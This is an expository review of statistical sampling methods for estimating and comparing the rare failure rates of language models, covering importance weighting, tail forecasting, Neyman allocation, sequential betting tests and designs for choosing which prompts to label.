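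In the drink template, the water part has 15 possible values, so the value 1 starts with a probability of 6.7%. If that value accounts for 86% of failures, its probability rises to about 15% on average after the first round and about 58% after ten. Finally, the method mixes in some of the original distribution, between 10% and 50% in these experiments.

As with Neyman allocation, an unweighted count would overstate the failure rate. *Importance weighting* corrects this. If a prompt Z has probability P(Z) in the population and Q(Z) in the sample, a failure on it counts as P(Z)/Q(Z) failures:

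estimated failure rate = (1/n) × Σ f(Z_i) × P(Z_i)/Q(Z_i)

where f is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. The prompt comes up Q(Z)/P(Z) times as often as it should, and each failure on it counts for correspondingly less, so the two effects cancel on average.

Model A fails on 1% of ordinary prompts and 31% of hard ones, which make up 10% of all prompts. If half of 1,500 sampled prompts are hard, the evaluator expects 7.5 ordinary failures and 232.5 hard ones, a raw failure rate of 16%. Each ordinary failure has a weight of 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, and each hard one has a weight of 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. The weighted total is 13.5 + 46.5 = 60 failures out of 1,500, which gives the correct rate of 4%.

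Kim and colleagues measured the gain as the reduction in the number of prompts needed for a 99% interval of a given width. The largest gain was 156-fold, for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on the fruit template with 16 votes per prompt, but this was exceptional. The gain on the same template was 2.75-fold with eight votes, and there was almost none with four. Across the 17 combinations of model and template with results at the largest number of votes, the median gain was about 4.6-fold when 10% of the sample came from the original distribution.

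Voting helps because it removes scattered errors and leaves the ones that particular prompts reliably cause. The authors expect smaller gains when the model answers each prompt only once, which is how most people use models. The published gains also come from the best of many combinations of batch size and test size, so an evaluator who must pick one in advance may see smaller gains.

Despite the paper's title, the lowest failure rate it estimates is 0.017%, which falls short of four nines (a failure rate of 0.01%). In the other ten combinations of model and template, the models never failed at the largest number of votes, so the method had no failures to use. For those, the paper reports an upper bound of 0.00053%, which is the 5.3/n bound of a 99% interval with n equal to a million. But those million votes reuse stored answers to about 100,000 prompts, so they carry less information than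 a million fresh votes would.

The method requires that the evaluator can describe each item with a list of parameters and knows the probability of every combination of them. Maths templates meet both requirements, but real user requests meet neither unless someone builds a model of the requests. The accuracy of the estimated failure rate then depends on how accurately that model represents them.

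Sampling from a learned distribution can also miss a group of failures. Mixing in the original distribution gives every prompt that can fail some chance of selection, which makes the weighted estimate unbiased, but the estimate can still be wrong most of the time. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 belongs to a group that always fails, which adds 0.01 percentage points to the failure rate. If the learned distribution excludes the group, only the 10% of draws from the original distribution can reach it. A sample of 10,000 would then contain an average of 0.1 prompts from the group. About 90% of such tests would miss the group, and the interval would not reflect the omission. In most of the rest, one failure with a weight of 10 would add 0.1 percentage points to the estimate, ten times the group's true contribution.

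Moving only 10% of the way in each round makes this less likely, because about 35% of the starting distribution for each blank remains after ten rounds. Kim and colleagues could also check their intervals because they had already run the models on all the prompts, but an evaluator who had done that would not need the method.

### Forecasting failures that testing never produced

Importance weighting works only if the test produces some failures, and deliberately causing severe ones may itself be dangerous. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates the risk from near misses. It replaces the pass/fail grade with the probability q that the model gives a harmful answer to a particular prompt. A model will nearly always pass a single trial of a prompt with q = 0.7%, but that prompt is much closer to causing a failure than one with q = 0.0001%.

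The method converts each q to a score, −log(−log q), and ranks the M tested prompts. It estimates the share of all prompts that score above the i-th highest as i/(M + 1). For the highest scores, usually the top ten, the logarithm of this share tends to fall roughly in a straight line as the score rises:

log(share of prompts scoring above s) ≈ a × s + b

The evaluator fits a and b and extends the line to prompts too rare to appear in the test. Suppose that one prompt in 100 scores above −2.0 and one in 1,000 above −1.6. The score rises by 0.4 each time prompts become ten times rarer, so one in a million should score above −0.4. These scores correspond to a 0.7% chance of a harmful answer for the one-in-1,000 prompt and a 22% chance for the one-in-a-million prompt.

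The same line also gives the share of prompts whose risk exceeds a chosen threshold. Jones and colleagues report that they could forecast this share well even when no tested prompt had crossed the threshold. The forecast depends on the assumed shape of the tail. A rival method that assumed a log-normal distribution moderately underestimated the most extreme scores, and therefore severely underestimated how often the behaviour would occur.

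*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) analyses the errors in forecasts of the highest score. Random variation usually makes the forecast slightly too high, because on a logarithmic scale the top scores in a sample are on average rarer than the method assumes. Curvature in the tail can push the forecast either way. The dangerous error occurs when the test happens to lack a rare kind of prompt, because the forecast is then based only on the common kinds and is too low.

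In a password-guarding game built to have this problem, specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of prompts, so a test of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. The problem also occurred with real user prompts marked as toxic, where the forecast was too low for all eleven language models tested. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

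No forecasting method can fix this if the common prompts carry little information about the rare ones, so Schwarzer and Niekum change the model. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small "test" and a large "deployment", and fine-tune the model to reduce the error when forecasting from the test to the deployment. On new passwords, the fine-tuning reduced the squared error about 60-fold.

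A model can become more predictable without becoming safer. In one version of the training, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33 while the highest probability of leaking a password rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The main method prevents this by keeping only the training signals that would lower a prompt's risk score. It is a tool for developers, since an outside evaluator usually can't retrain the model. It also needs risk scores for deployment-sized sets of prompts during training, so it saves trials only if the developer will later make many forecasts from small tests.

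## The case for letting early results set the allocation

Neyman allocation gives more trials to the groups whose results vary most, but the evaluator doesn't know how much they vary until some results are in. The third view is that early results should set the allocation. The evaluator runs a small pilot, estimates each group's variance from it, and gives the remaining trials to the groups where they will reduce the error most. An equal split also relies on a guess about variance, because for equally important groups it is best only if they all vary equally.

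The possible gain is large. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs*, ran six open-weight models 1,024 times on each of 1,418 problems. They calculated that an evaluator who already knew every pass rate could divide a smaller number of runs among a benchmark's problems so that the variance of the benchmark score fell, on average, to about 40% of its value under an equal split. Practical methods achieve only part of this gain, and carelessly designed ones do worse than an equal split.

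### Two-step Neyman allocation

The basic algorithm has four steps:

1. Run a pilot of m trials in each group and calculate the group's standard deviation, S_j, from its failure rate.
2. Work out how much one more trial in each group would reduce the variance of the overall estimate. For a group with weight w_j and n_j trials so far, the reduction is w_j²S_j²/n_j − w_j²S_j²/(n_j + 1), or w_j²S_j²/(n_j(n_j + 1)).
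3. Assign the next trial to the group with the largest reduction, and repeat until the budget is used up.
4. Run the assigned trials and combine the groups' failure rates using their weights.

Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026), in *TS-Neyman*, prove that assigning trials one at a time in this way gives the best possible whole-number allocation for the given standard deviations. It is the square-root rule without the fractions. (The same arithmetic shares out seats in the US House of Representatives among the states.)

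Suppose a fixed benchmark has three items, on which a model fails 50%, 10% and 5% of the time, and the budget is 300 runs. A pilot of 20 runs per item produces the expected 10, 2 and 1 failures, so the estimated standard deviations are 0.50, 0.30 and 0.22. The next 14 runs all go to the first item. The final totals are 147, 89 and 64 runs, and the standard error of the average failure rate is 1.96 percentage points, compared with 2.07 for 100 runs per item. An equal split would need about 12% more runs to reach the same standard error.

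Pooling the pilot with the later runs can bias the estimated failure rate. If an item has too few failures in the pilot, it gets few further runs and its estimate stays too low. If it has too many, it gets more runs, which correct the estimate. For rare failures, the pooled rate therefore tends to be too low. Shen and colleagues avoid this by averaging the pilot and the second stage separately, then combining the two averages with a weight fixed in advance. This method requires at least one new run of every item in the second stage.

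### Pilots that find no failures

The main objection to this algorithm is that a group with no failures in the pilot has an estimated variance of zero, so it gets no more runs. With a pilot of only five runs per item, there is a 43% chance that the second and third items in the example pass every run while the first passes some and fails others. All the remaining runs then go to the first item. The estimated average failure rate is about 16.7%, with a calculated standard error of only about 1 point, when the true rate is 21.7%.

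This is likely when failures are rare. By the rule of three, a pilot needs about 3/p trials in a group with failure rate p to have a 95% chance of finding at least one failure. That is 150 trials for model B's rate of 2%, and 3,000 trials, the whole budget of the running example, for a rate of 0.1%.

Morikawa and colleagues simulated the problem with five groups of 1,000 to 50,000 items, in which the model's error rate ranged from 2% in the largest group to 35% in the smallest. They compared each method's mean squared error with that of an evaluator who knew the variances:

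| Method | Mean squared error, relative to known variances |
|---|---|
| Equal allocation | 1.4 to 1.5 |
| Two-step, using the pilot's variances as they stand | 3.8 to 37.9 |
| One trial at a time, using the variances estimated so far | 4.7 to 78.8 |
| TS-Neyman | 1.0 to 1.1 |

The ranges cover budgets from 100 to 2,000 trials. A larger budget doesn't help if the rule has stopped sampling a group. On a real set of online comments, which Morikawa and colleagues grouped by a classifier's confidence, the two-step method's relative error rose from 1.3 with 100 labels to 15.7 with 2,000.

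Even without zeros, a small pilot can lead to a worse allocation than an even split. *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots* (Cai and Rafi, 2022) examines experiments with a treatment group and a control group. With normally distributed outcomes and a pilot of 20, the estimated Neyman split was worse than an even split whenever the ratio of the two standard deviations was between 0.70 and 1.43. With a pilot of 50, the range was 0.81 to 1.23. The range is wider for outcomes with occasional extreme values, because these make variances harder to estimate.

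Models A and B rarely fail, and their standard deviations have a ratio of 1.40. If the evaluator uses an even split whenever either model has no failures in the pilot, it takes roughly 200 pilot trials per model before the estimated split is better on average than an even one. Because the best possible split barely improves on an even one for these two models, a pilot isn't worth running just to choose the split.

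Cai and Rafi also show that, with two groups, the best allocation can at most halve the variance compared with an even split, while an allocation based on a bad estimate can increase it without limit. The possible gain is greater with more groups, which is why the better results for adaptive allocation come from benchmarks with many items.

### Offsets, minimum shares and posterior sampling

One remedy is to add an offset so that no estimated variance is zero. In the three-item example, the evaluator could add half a failure and half a pass to each item's pilot results. An item with no failures in five runs then has an estimated failure rate of 0.5/6, or 8.3%, and a standard deviation of 0.28. If the first item failed three times, the allocation becomes 142, 79 and 79 runs, which is close to the best allocation despite the tiny pilot.

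Another safeguard is to guarantee each group a minimum share. *When and How to Pilot* (2026) attributes the damage to trusting a small estimated variance, and discusses a trimmed version of the rule as protection. Cai and Rafi tested ways of pulling the estimated split towards an even one. Morikawa and colleagues also recommend a minimum number of samples per group, because a method that minimises the error of an overall average may take very few samples from a group that is small or seldom fails, even if failures there matter most for safety.

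*Posterior sampling*, the method in TS-Neyman, accounts for uncertainty in each group's variance. After every trial, the program draws a plausible variance for each group at random from the range that the results so far allow. It treats these draws as the true variances and gives the next trial to the group where another trial would reduce the error most. A group with few trials has a wide range of plausible variances, so the program sometimes draws a high one and gives that group another trial. As results accumulate, each group's draws settle near its true variance and the allocation approaches Neyman's.

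On the online comments, the classifier's error rate was 31% in the least confident group and 2% in the most confident. TS-Neyman gave the least confident group 695 of 2,000 labels on average, close to the ideal 703, while the one-at-a-time rule without posterior sampling gave it 1,506. TS-Neyman's mean squared error was within about 8% of the ideal allocation's at every budget. But equal allocation's was also within 21%, so on these data the danger of a bad adaptive rule was much greater than the benefit of a good one.

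### Repeated runs on a fixed benchmark

Posterior sampling chooses each trial only after the previous one is graded, which is slow when a computer could run hundreds of trials at once. Shen and colleagues instead use a single pilot and get more information from it by considering all the items together. Their statistical model estimates the benchmark's average pass rate and how much the items differ. An item that passes all four of its pilot runs is probably very reliable if most other items always pass or always fail, but this is less certain if most have mixed results. In either case, the item's estimated variance is greater than zero.

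The size of the pilot and its weight in the final average are fixed before testing. For 100 problems and an average of 16 runs per problem, the pilot uses six runs per problem and has a weight of 0.35. The table averages results over 107 combinations of model and benchmark, and gives variances as a percentage of the variance under equal repetition.

| Average runs per problem | Pass rates known in advance | Pilot variances as they stand | Shen and colleagues' method |
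|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 41% | 94% | 87% |
| 16 | 40% | 93% | 80% |
| 32 | 40% | 92% | 73% |
| 64 | 39% | 92% | 66% |

The third column shows the method's best case, because Shen and colleagues chose its pilot sizes after seeing which worked best. For a benchmark of 100 problems with 64 runs per problem, the best pilot used 55 of the 64 runs, which left few to reallocate. Their own method also had slightly lower error than a version of TS-Neyman that they adapted to pass/fail results.

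The method did worse than equal repetition on one combination, with up to 2.4% higher variance. That combination used a set of 100 maths problems, each of which the model nearly always passed or nearly always failed. Safety tests may often be similar, with most prompts never producing a failure.

Waiting for the pilot also takes time. To shorten the wait, the program uses partial results to start second-stage runs it will probably need, and discards any surplus. With 64 runs per problem, the adaptive method took 7% longer than equal repetition, while matching its precision with extra equal runs took 43% longer. With eight runs per problem, the adaptive method took 11% longer and the extra equal runs only 4%, so the adaptive method wasn't worth using.

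These gains apply only to the fixed benchmark. An evaluator who wants the failure rate on a wider population still needs more items.

### A smaller model in place of a pilot

When human grading is the main cost, the evaluator may be able to estimate the variances roughly without paying for any labels. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this by running a smaller, cheaper model ten times on every item, sorting the answers by meaning, and measuring how much they disagree. Items on which all ten answers agree form one group, and the rest form four groups of equal size, from least to most disagreement.

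For each group, the method then calculates p_h, the average share of the ten answers that give the most common answer. If the group contains N_h items, its number of labels is proportional to

N_h × (√(p_h(1 − p_h)) + 0.75)

The square root stands in for the unknown standard deviation of the larger model's grades, and 0.75 is an offset. Since the square root is never more than 0.5, the term in brackets lies between 0.75 and 1.25. An item in the most uncertain group is therefore at most 1.67 times as likely to get a label as one in the most certain group, so the method adjusts allocation by natural shares only cautiously.

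Within each group, the evaluator picks items at random and then weights the group's result by the group's size. Because the allocation doesn't depend on the larger model's grades, a poor smaller model makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

Liu and colleagues tested this on three sets of academic questions and one set of questions about images. With 70 labels, the mean squared error was up to 28% lower than with random sampling, and the method needed 22.9% fewer labels on average for the same precision. An alternative that weighted each item individually did no better than random sampling. When the smaller model was confident about an item that was difficult for the larger one, that item was rarely picked but had a very large weight when it was.

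All four benchmarks have known right answers, and the method assumes that the same questions tend to be hard for both models. These experiments don't test whether a small model's disagreements would also reveal the prompts on which a larger one occasionally behaves dangerously.

### Counting the items a model handles reliably

The best allocation depends on what the evaluator wants to know. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2026) estimates the number of items on which a model's pass rate exceeds a threshold, such as 90%. With a prior that slightly favours extreme rates, an item's pass rate after r passes in n runs has the distribution Beta(r + ½, n − r + ½). This distribution gives the probability q that the item's pass rate is above the threshold, and the variance of the count is the sum of q(1 − q) over all items.

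If an item has passed ten runs out of ten, q is about 86%, and the item contributes 0.12 to the variance. If an item has passed two out of five, q is only 0.2%, and it contributes 0.002. The program next runs the item for which another run has the largest expected reduction in variance. It soon stops choosing the second item, although Neyman allocation for an average would favour that item because its results are so variable.

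Kher and colleagues compared this *greedy* rule with running all the items in turn. The greedy rule needed 40% fewer runs to reach the same accuracy on GAIA (web research questions), 47% fewer on ALFWorld (simulated household tasks), and 48% fewer on MT-Bench (where a judge chose between two models' answers). A version with posterior sampling was generally slightly less efficient.

The greedy rule saved no runs on JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests, when the threshold was a 95% refusal rate. The model refused nearly all the requests nearly every time, so almost every request needed many runs to show that its refusal rate was above 95%. With thresholds of 80% or less, the rule saved 54% to 84% of the runs. Adaptive allocation therefore helps least when a model is very reliable and the standard is very strict, which is a common situation in safety testing.

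To compare two systems, Kher and colleagues add up each item's expected reductions for both, pick the item with the largest total, and run both systems on it. Both systems therefore get the same number of runs on every item, so unequal allocation can't explain a difference between them. In their simulation of 50 prompts, the systems differed on ten, where system A had a pass rate of 60% and system B 99%.

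| Runs per system | Rule | Picks the better system | Same allocation for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | Each item in turn | 73.5% | 100% |
| 25 | Joint greedy rule | 84.1% | 100% |
| 25 | Separate greedy rules | 91.8% | 6.3% |
| 50 | Each item in turn | 93.9% | 100% |
| 50 | Joint greedy rule | 99.4% | 100% |
| 50 | Separate greedy rules | 99.8% | 0.1% |

The joint rule was clearly better than running the items in turn. But because it kept the allocation identical, it picked the better system less often than separate rules did. This was one simulation with a simple set of pass rates, so the gap could be quite different elsewhere.

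### Stopping when the result is clear

The evaluator can also use early results to decide when to stop. This saves trials when the difference between two models is large, but an ordinary significance test isn't valid when used this way. A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm if it is run once, at a planned sample size. If the evaluator tests after each tenth of the trials and stops at the first significant result, the chance of a false alarm rises to about 19%. If the evaluator keeps adding trials and testing indefinitely, a false alarm becomes practically certain, because random variation will eventually push the result past the significance threshold.

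The evaluator needs a test whose error rate holds no matter when testing stops, which statisticians call *anytime-valid*. One such test is a series of bets against the hypothesis that the models are equally good. The evaluator starts with an imaginary wealth of 1. Each time the models disagree on an item, the evaluator multiplies the wealth by 1.5 if the new model wins and by 0.5 if it loses. If the models are equally good, these factors average 1, so the expected wealth is never more than 1, whatever the rule for stopping. The chance of ever reaching 20 is therefore at most 1 in 20, because if it were higher, stopping at 20 would give an expected wealth above 1.

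Suppose model B replaces model A and wins 75% of their disagreements, as in the earlier example where they disagree on 4% of items. The logarithm of the wealth grows by an average of 0.75 × ln 1.5 + 0.25 × ln 0.5, or 0.13, per disagreement. The wealth reaches 20 after about 23 disagreements, or 570 shared items. A one-sided test of fixed size needs about 610 shared items for 80% power. The betting test will sometimes take much longer than its average, but it stops sooner if the difference is larger than expected, and the evaluator can look at the results at any time.

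### Deciding whether an update is better

Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026), in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, combine betting with adaptive labelling in a method called SOLD. An AI judge assesses the old and new model versions' answers to every prompt, and people label a few of them. A prompt scores 1 if only the new version is right, −1 if only the old one is, and 0 otherwise. The average score θ is the change in accuracy. For a tolerance δ, such as 5 percentage points, the update is an improvement if θ is above δ, a deterioration if θ is below −δ, and negligible if θ is in between.

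SOLD runs four betting tests at once to check whether θ is above or below each of the two limits. One test is enough to declare an improvement or a deterioration, but declaring a negligible change requires two, one for each limit. A decision is wrong only if a test rejects a true hypothesis, and at most two of the hypotheses can be true. Each test must therefore reach a wealth of 40 before it rejects. If its hypothesis is true, the probability of this is at most 2.5%, which keeps the total risk of a wrong decision within 5%.

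The judge gives a probability for each of the three scores on every prompt, and these produce a predicted score m. Let μ be the average prediction over all prompts, and let r be how often the program picks a prompt compared with uniform sampling. If a person labels the prompt and its score is Y, the resulting estimate of θ is

Z = μ + (Y − m)/r

Dividing by r corrects for picking some prompts more often than others, so Z is correct on average even if the judge is biased. The test for an improvement then multiplies its wealth by 1 + λ(Z − δ), where λ is the size of the bet. Wealth must never become negative, so the worst label that any single prompt could receive limits the bet on every prompt.

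Neyman allocation works badly here because it rarely picks prompts on which the judge is confident. Zhou, Xie and Liu give an example with two prompts. On the first, the judge is 99% sure that only the new version is right, so the predicted score is 0.985. A score of −1 is very unlikely, but it would be 1.985 below the prediction. On the second, the judge gives each version a 40% chance of being the only one that is right, so the predicted score is 0 and the actual score can fall only 1 below it. Neyman allocation picks the first prompt about a sixth as often as the second. Calculating Z involves dividing the shortfall by r, which is much smaller for the first prompt, so a score of −1 there would make Z extremely negative. The first prompt therefore restricts the bet about eleven times as much as the second.

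Suppose half of all prompts resemble the first and half the second, the judge's probabilities are right, and δ is 0.05. Under Neyman allocation, the largest safe bet is 0.16, and reaching a wealth of 40 takes about 59 draws. If the program instead picks prompts in proportion to how far their scores could fall below the prediction, the largest safe bet is 0.95, and a smaller bet that balances risk against growth reaches the same wealth in about 26 draws.

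SOLD picks each prompt at least in proportion to that possible shortfall, and distributes the remaining draws so that the logarithm of the wealth grows as fast as possible. Mixing Neyman allocation with uniform sampling also guarantees a minimum, but that minimum is the same for every prompt on which the versions' answers differ, regardless of the shortfall. In some cases, an equal mixture of the two needs nearly twice as many draws as the best design.

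In simulations with 3,000 prompts, Neyman allocation needed 6.5 times as many labels as SOLD on average. It needed more labels when the judge was more accurate. In the hardest case, raising the judge's accuracy from 93.3% to 99.9% increased the number of labels Neyman allocation needed from 1,426 to 2,743, because the judge was confident about more prompts. SOLD needed 518 labels with the most accurate judge.

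Zhou, Xie and Liu also replayed the methods on real answers with known grades. EVOUNA contains answers to factual questions from five systems, with human grades. They treated four pairs of systems as updates, and used two question sets and two tolerances, for 16 cases in all. SOLD needed the fewest labels in 12 of them. On MMLU-Pro, they tested four updates of open-weight models at two tolerances, with Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge. SOLD needed the fewest labels in all eight cases when it also used the labels to correct the judge's probabilities. Without that correction, the other methods compared with it as follows:

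| Method on MMLU-Pro | Labels needed, relative to SOLD |
|---|---|
| Uniform sampling with the judge's predictions | 1.36 |
| Half Neyman allocation, half uniform sampling | 1.82 |
| Uniform sampling without the judge | 5.41 |
| Neyman allocation with the judge's predictions | 9.47 |

No method made a wrong decision in any of the 28,800 replays on the two datasets. Most of the reduction in labels came from using the judge's predictions. Uniform sampling with those predictions needed only about a third more labels than SOLD and is much simpler, so it is a reasonable choice for an evaluator who doesn't want to calculate the best design.

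Stopping early saves less when the true change is close to the tolerance. In the four EVOUNA cases where the update was an improvement, accuracy exceeded the tolerance by only 0.8 to 2.4 points. In those cases, SOLD still needed about half as many labels as it would take to label every question on which the two versions gave different answers.

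## How far the two aims compete for the same trials

SOLD saves labels by choosing prompts that help to show whether an update is better. Those labels may be of little use for estimating how often either version fails, because the best prompts for comparing two models are not always the best for measuring each one. The best split of trials between models is the same for both aims. The best number of repeats per item usually differs only slightly, but the best choice of items to grade can differ greatly.

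### Splitting trials between models

When A and B answer separately drawn items, the variance of the estimated difference is the sum of the variances of the two estimated rates, so the same split minimises both. In the running example, that split is about 1,750 trials for A and 1,250 for B. An evaluator who wants equally precise rates for the two models would instead give A 1,986 trials and B 1,014. Each rate then has a standard error of 0.44 percentage points, and the difference has a standard error of 0.62 points, the same as under an equal split.

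Sharing items doesn't make either rate less precise. With 1,500 trials per model, each model answers a random sample of 1,500 items whether or not the other model answers the same ones. Only combinations of the two rates change, because they depend on the covariance C between the models' results. Writing v for p(1 − p),

Var(A − B) = (v_A + v_B − 2C)/n

Var((A + B)/2) = (v_A + v_B + 2C)/(4n)

If both models fail on 1% of items, C is 0.01 − 0.04 × 0.02, or 0.0092. The standard errors, in percentage points, are:

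| 1,500 trials per model | A's rate | B's rate | Difference | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate items | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| Shared items | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.36 |

The average becomes less precise because an unusually easy sample lowers both measured rates. That matters to a company that sends half its traffic to each model and wants to predict total failures. Most evaluators have little use for the average, and for them sharing a sample is a clear gain, since it also halves the number of items to write. Separate samples do cover twice as many items, which helps if the evaluator is also looking for new kinds of failure.

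Sharing items also moves the best split for estimating the difference to about 1,508 trials for A and 1,492 for B, because items that only A answers have no matching result from B. The best split for estimating the two rates is still 1,750 and 1,250, but an equal split raises the sum of their variances by only 3%.

When both models answer every item on a fixed benchmark, the only sampling error comes from randomness in their answers, which is independent between models. The covariance between the two estimated failure rates is therefore zero, and the variance of their difference again equals the sum of their variances. If the evaluator reduces that sum by dividing repeats among the items differently, the variance of the difference falls by the same amount.

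### Choosing which items to grade

The two aims conflict much more when the evaluator can choose which items to grade. Suppose A and B have already answered a large pool of prompts, and people can label the answers to only some of them. *Active Risk Estimation* (Sawade, Landwehr and colleagues, 2010) works out which prompts to label when estimating one model's failure rate. *Active Comparison of Prediction Models* (Sawade, Landwehr and Scheffer, 2012) does the same for the difference between two models' failure rates.

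Both methods use importance weighting, in which a prompt's weight w is P(x)/Q(x), its probability in the population divided by its probability in the sample. Here the estimate divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of trials:

estimated failure rate = Σ w_i f_i / Σ w_i

where f is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. If R is the true rate, the error of this estimate is Σ w_i(f_i − R)/Σ w_i. The weights average 1, so in a large sample the denominator is close to n, and the variance is approximately

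(1/n) × Σ_x P(x)² g(x)/Q(x)

where g(x) is the average of (f − R)² for prompt x. This sum has the same shape as Σ a_j/n_j, with P(x)²g(x) in place of a_j and Q(x) in place of the number of trials. By the square-root rule, the best Q(x) is therefore proportional to P(x)√g(x).

Let π(x) be the probability that the model fails on prompt x. Then (f − R)² equals (1 − R)² with probability π(x) and R² otherwise, so g(x) is (1 − 2R)π(x) + R². The best sampling distribution for one failure rate is

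Q(x) ∝ P(x) × √((1 − 2R)π(x) + R²)

For a model that fails less than half the time, this favours the prompts on which it is most likely to fail.

For a difference, replace f by A's score minus B's, and R by the true difference Δ. If b(x) is the probability that only A fails on the prompt and c(x) the probability that only B does, the same steps give

Q(x) ∝ P(x) × √(b(x) + c(x) − 2Δ(b(x) − c(x)) + Δ²)

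When Δ is small, this is close to the square root of the chance that exactly one model fails. A prompt that both models are certain to fail gets top priority in the design for a single rate, but here it gets the same low priority as one that both are certain to pass. Sawade and colleagues also prove that, in large samples, this distribution gives a significance test the best chance of detecting the difference.

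To see how large the conflict can be, suppose an automatic judge has sorted the pool into three groups:

| Group | Share of prompts | Both fail | Only A fails | Only B fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared weakness | 2% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Disputed | 8% | 0% | 37.5% | 12.5% |
| Ordinary | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

As in the running example, A fails on 4% of prompts, B on 2%, and both on 1%. With 3,000 human labels, the evaluator can check both models' answers to 1,500 prompts. The formulas give these standard errors, in percentage points:

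| How the evaluator picks prompts | Prompts from the shared-weakness group | A's rate | B's rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 30 | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| Best for the difference | 8 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| Half best for A's rate, half best for B's | 280 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.22 |

The design for the difference measures both rates less precisely than random sampling. It picks only about eight prompts from the shared-weakness group, although that group accounts for a quarter of A's failures and half of B's. The design for the two rates loses much less precision on the difference, and would need 36% more labels to match the best precision there. The design for the difference would need 4.5 times as many labels to measure A's rate as precisely as the design for the two rates does, and more than ten times as many for B's.

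These figures assume that the evaluator already knows how often each model fails in each group, and that the sorting puts every failure in the two small groups. With a weaker judge, all the gains over random sampling would be smaller.

### Grading only the disagreements

When every question has two possible answers and the two models disagree, exactly one of them is wrong. The evaluator can find these disagreements without labels, then label a random sample of them. Sawade and colleagues found that this simple rule picked the better model almost as well as their full method.

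Suppose models A and B give different answers to 4% of a pool of 100,000 questions. Among these, A is wrong 75% of the time and B 25% of the time, a difference of 50 points. *Active Evaluation of Predictive Models* (Sawade, 2013) explains that the evaluator must multiply this difference by the share of questions on which the models disagree, which gives an overall difference of 2 points. About 46 labelled disagreements give a standard error of 0.51 points, the same as 1,500 random questions. A random sample of 1,500 would contain about 60 disagreements, and the other 1,440 questions would provide almost no information about the difference.

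This design can't give either model's failure rate, because it never samples questions that both models fail. Model A's rate could be anything from 3% to 99%, and labelling more disagreements would not narrow that range.

The evaluator can fix this by labeling some agreements too. If the evaluator labels 300 disagreements and 1,200 agreements, and weights them by 4% and 96%, the standard error is about 0.30 points for each rate and 0.20 for the difference. All three standard errors are well below those for random sampling, and the evaluator only needs to know in advance whether the two answers match.

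The method is harder to use with language models that write free text. Two answers to the same prompt nearly always differ in wording, so a difference doesn't mean that one is a failure. An automatic judge can flag pairs that probably contain exactly one failure, but its mistakes put some real disagreements into the agreement group, which is another reason to sample that group. The method also saves only labels, so it helps little when running the models is the main cost, because the evaluator has to run them to find the disagreements.

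### Experiments with the two sampling designs

The 2010 experiments tested the design for a single failure rate. Sawade and colleagues trained a spam filter on emails received up to February 2008 and measured its error rate on later ones, which was 2.45%. The method used the filter's confidence to estimate π(x), so it mostly picked emails for which that confidence was low. Labelling 70 emails chosen this way gave about as accurate an estimate as labelling 200 chosen at random. The method also beat random sampling for a classifier trained on one set of handwritten digits and tested on distinguishing fours from nines in another.

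The method failed with a naive Bayes classifier, a simple type of model that tends to be overconfident. The classifier gave several wrong answers with almost complete confidence. The method rarely picked those cases, and random sampling was more accurate. A similar failure is a serious danger in safety testing, where an evaluator might estimate π(x) from a model's confidence or from a judge that misses the same errors as the model.

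In the 2012 experiments, Sawade and colleagues measured how often each sampling method picked the better of two models. The method designed to estimate the difference between models needed 70% to 90% fewer labels than random sampling, and 60% to 85% fewer when there were more than two models to compare. The tasks included spam filters trained at different times and 13 systems for recognising cars in photographs.

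The experiments also included a design for estimating the two absolute rates, which drew half its sample from each model's best distribution. Sawade's thesis gives exact figures for two tasks in which models predict a number, one using data on abalone (a shellfish) and the other using data on a robot arm. The evaluator kept adding labels, up to 800, until the difference was significant at the 5% level.

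| Task and design | Labels used on average | Reached significance | Picked the wrong model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone, design for the difference | 362 | 83% | 0.7% |
| Abalone, design for the two rates | 485 | 66% | 1.8% |
| Abalone, random sampling | 545 | 52% | 1.9% |
| Robot arm, design for the difference | 355 | 80% | 1.2% |
| Robot arm, design for the two rates | 429 | 69% | 1.9% |
| Robot arm, random sampling | 445 | 66% | 2.3% |

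The design for the two rates was better than random sampling on both tasks, but on the robot arm it used only 4% fewer labels. It therefore kept less of the benefit than the three-group example suggests. Part of the reason may be that these tasks have no pass or fail. A model's error on each case is a number, and the cases with the most uncertain errors need not be those on which two models differ. (Testing after every label also raises the false-alarm rate above 5%, as Sawade notes, so the significance figures are useful only for comparing the designs.)

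These experiments scored each design only on how well it compared models. They show how much worse an evaluator estimates the difference between models' failure rates when trials are allocated to measure each rate, but not how poorly an evaluator would measure the rates when trials are allocated to estimate the difference.

### Repeats and new items

The best number of repeats also depends on the aim. V is the variance of the failure probability across items, and E is the average variance between repeated answers to the same item. Suppose two models with the same V and E each answer n shared items K times. An item costs c_item to write and check, and a run costs c_run, so the total cost is n(c_item + 2Kc_run).

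Each model's rate has variance (V + E/K)/n. For a fixed budget, n is inversely proportional to the cost per item, so the best K minimises

(V + E/K)(c_item + 2Kc_run) = Vc_item + 2Ec_run + 2KVc_run + Ec_item/K

Only the last two terms depend on K. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

K = √(E × c_item/(2V × c_run))

The 2 appears because both models use each item, which halves the item's cost per model. An item must therefore cost twice as much as in the single-model case before repeats become worthwhile. For the programming problems that Zhou and colleagues tested, the break-even cost of an item rises from 3.5 times the cost of a run to about 7 times.

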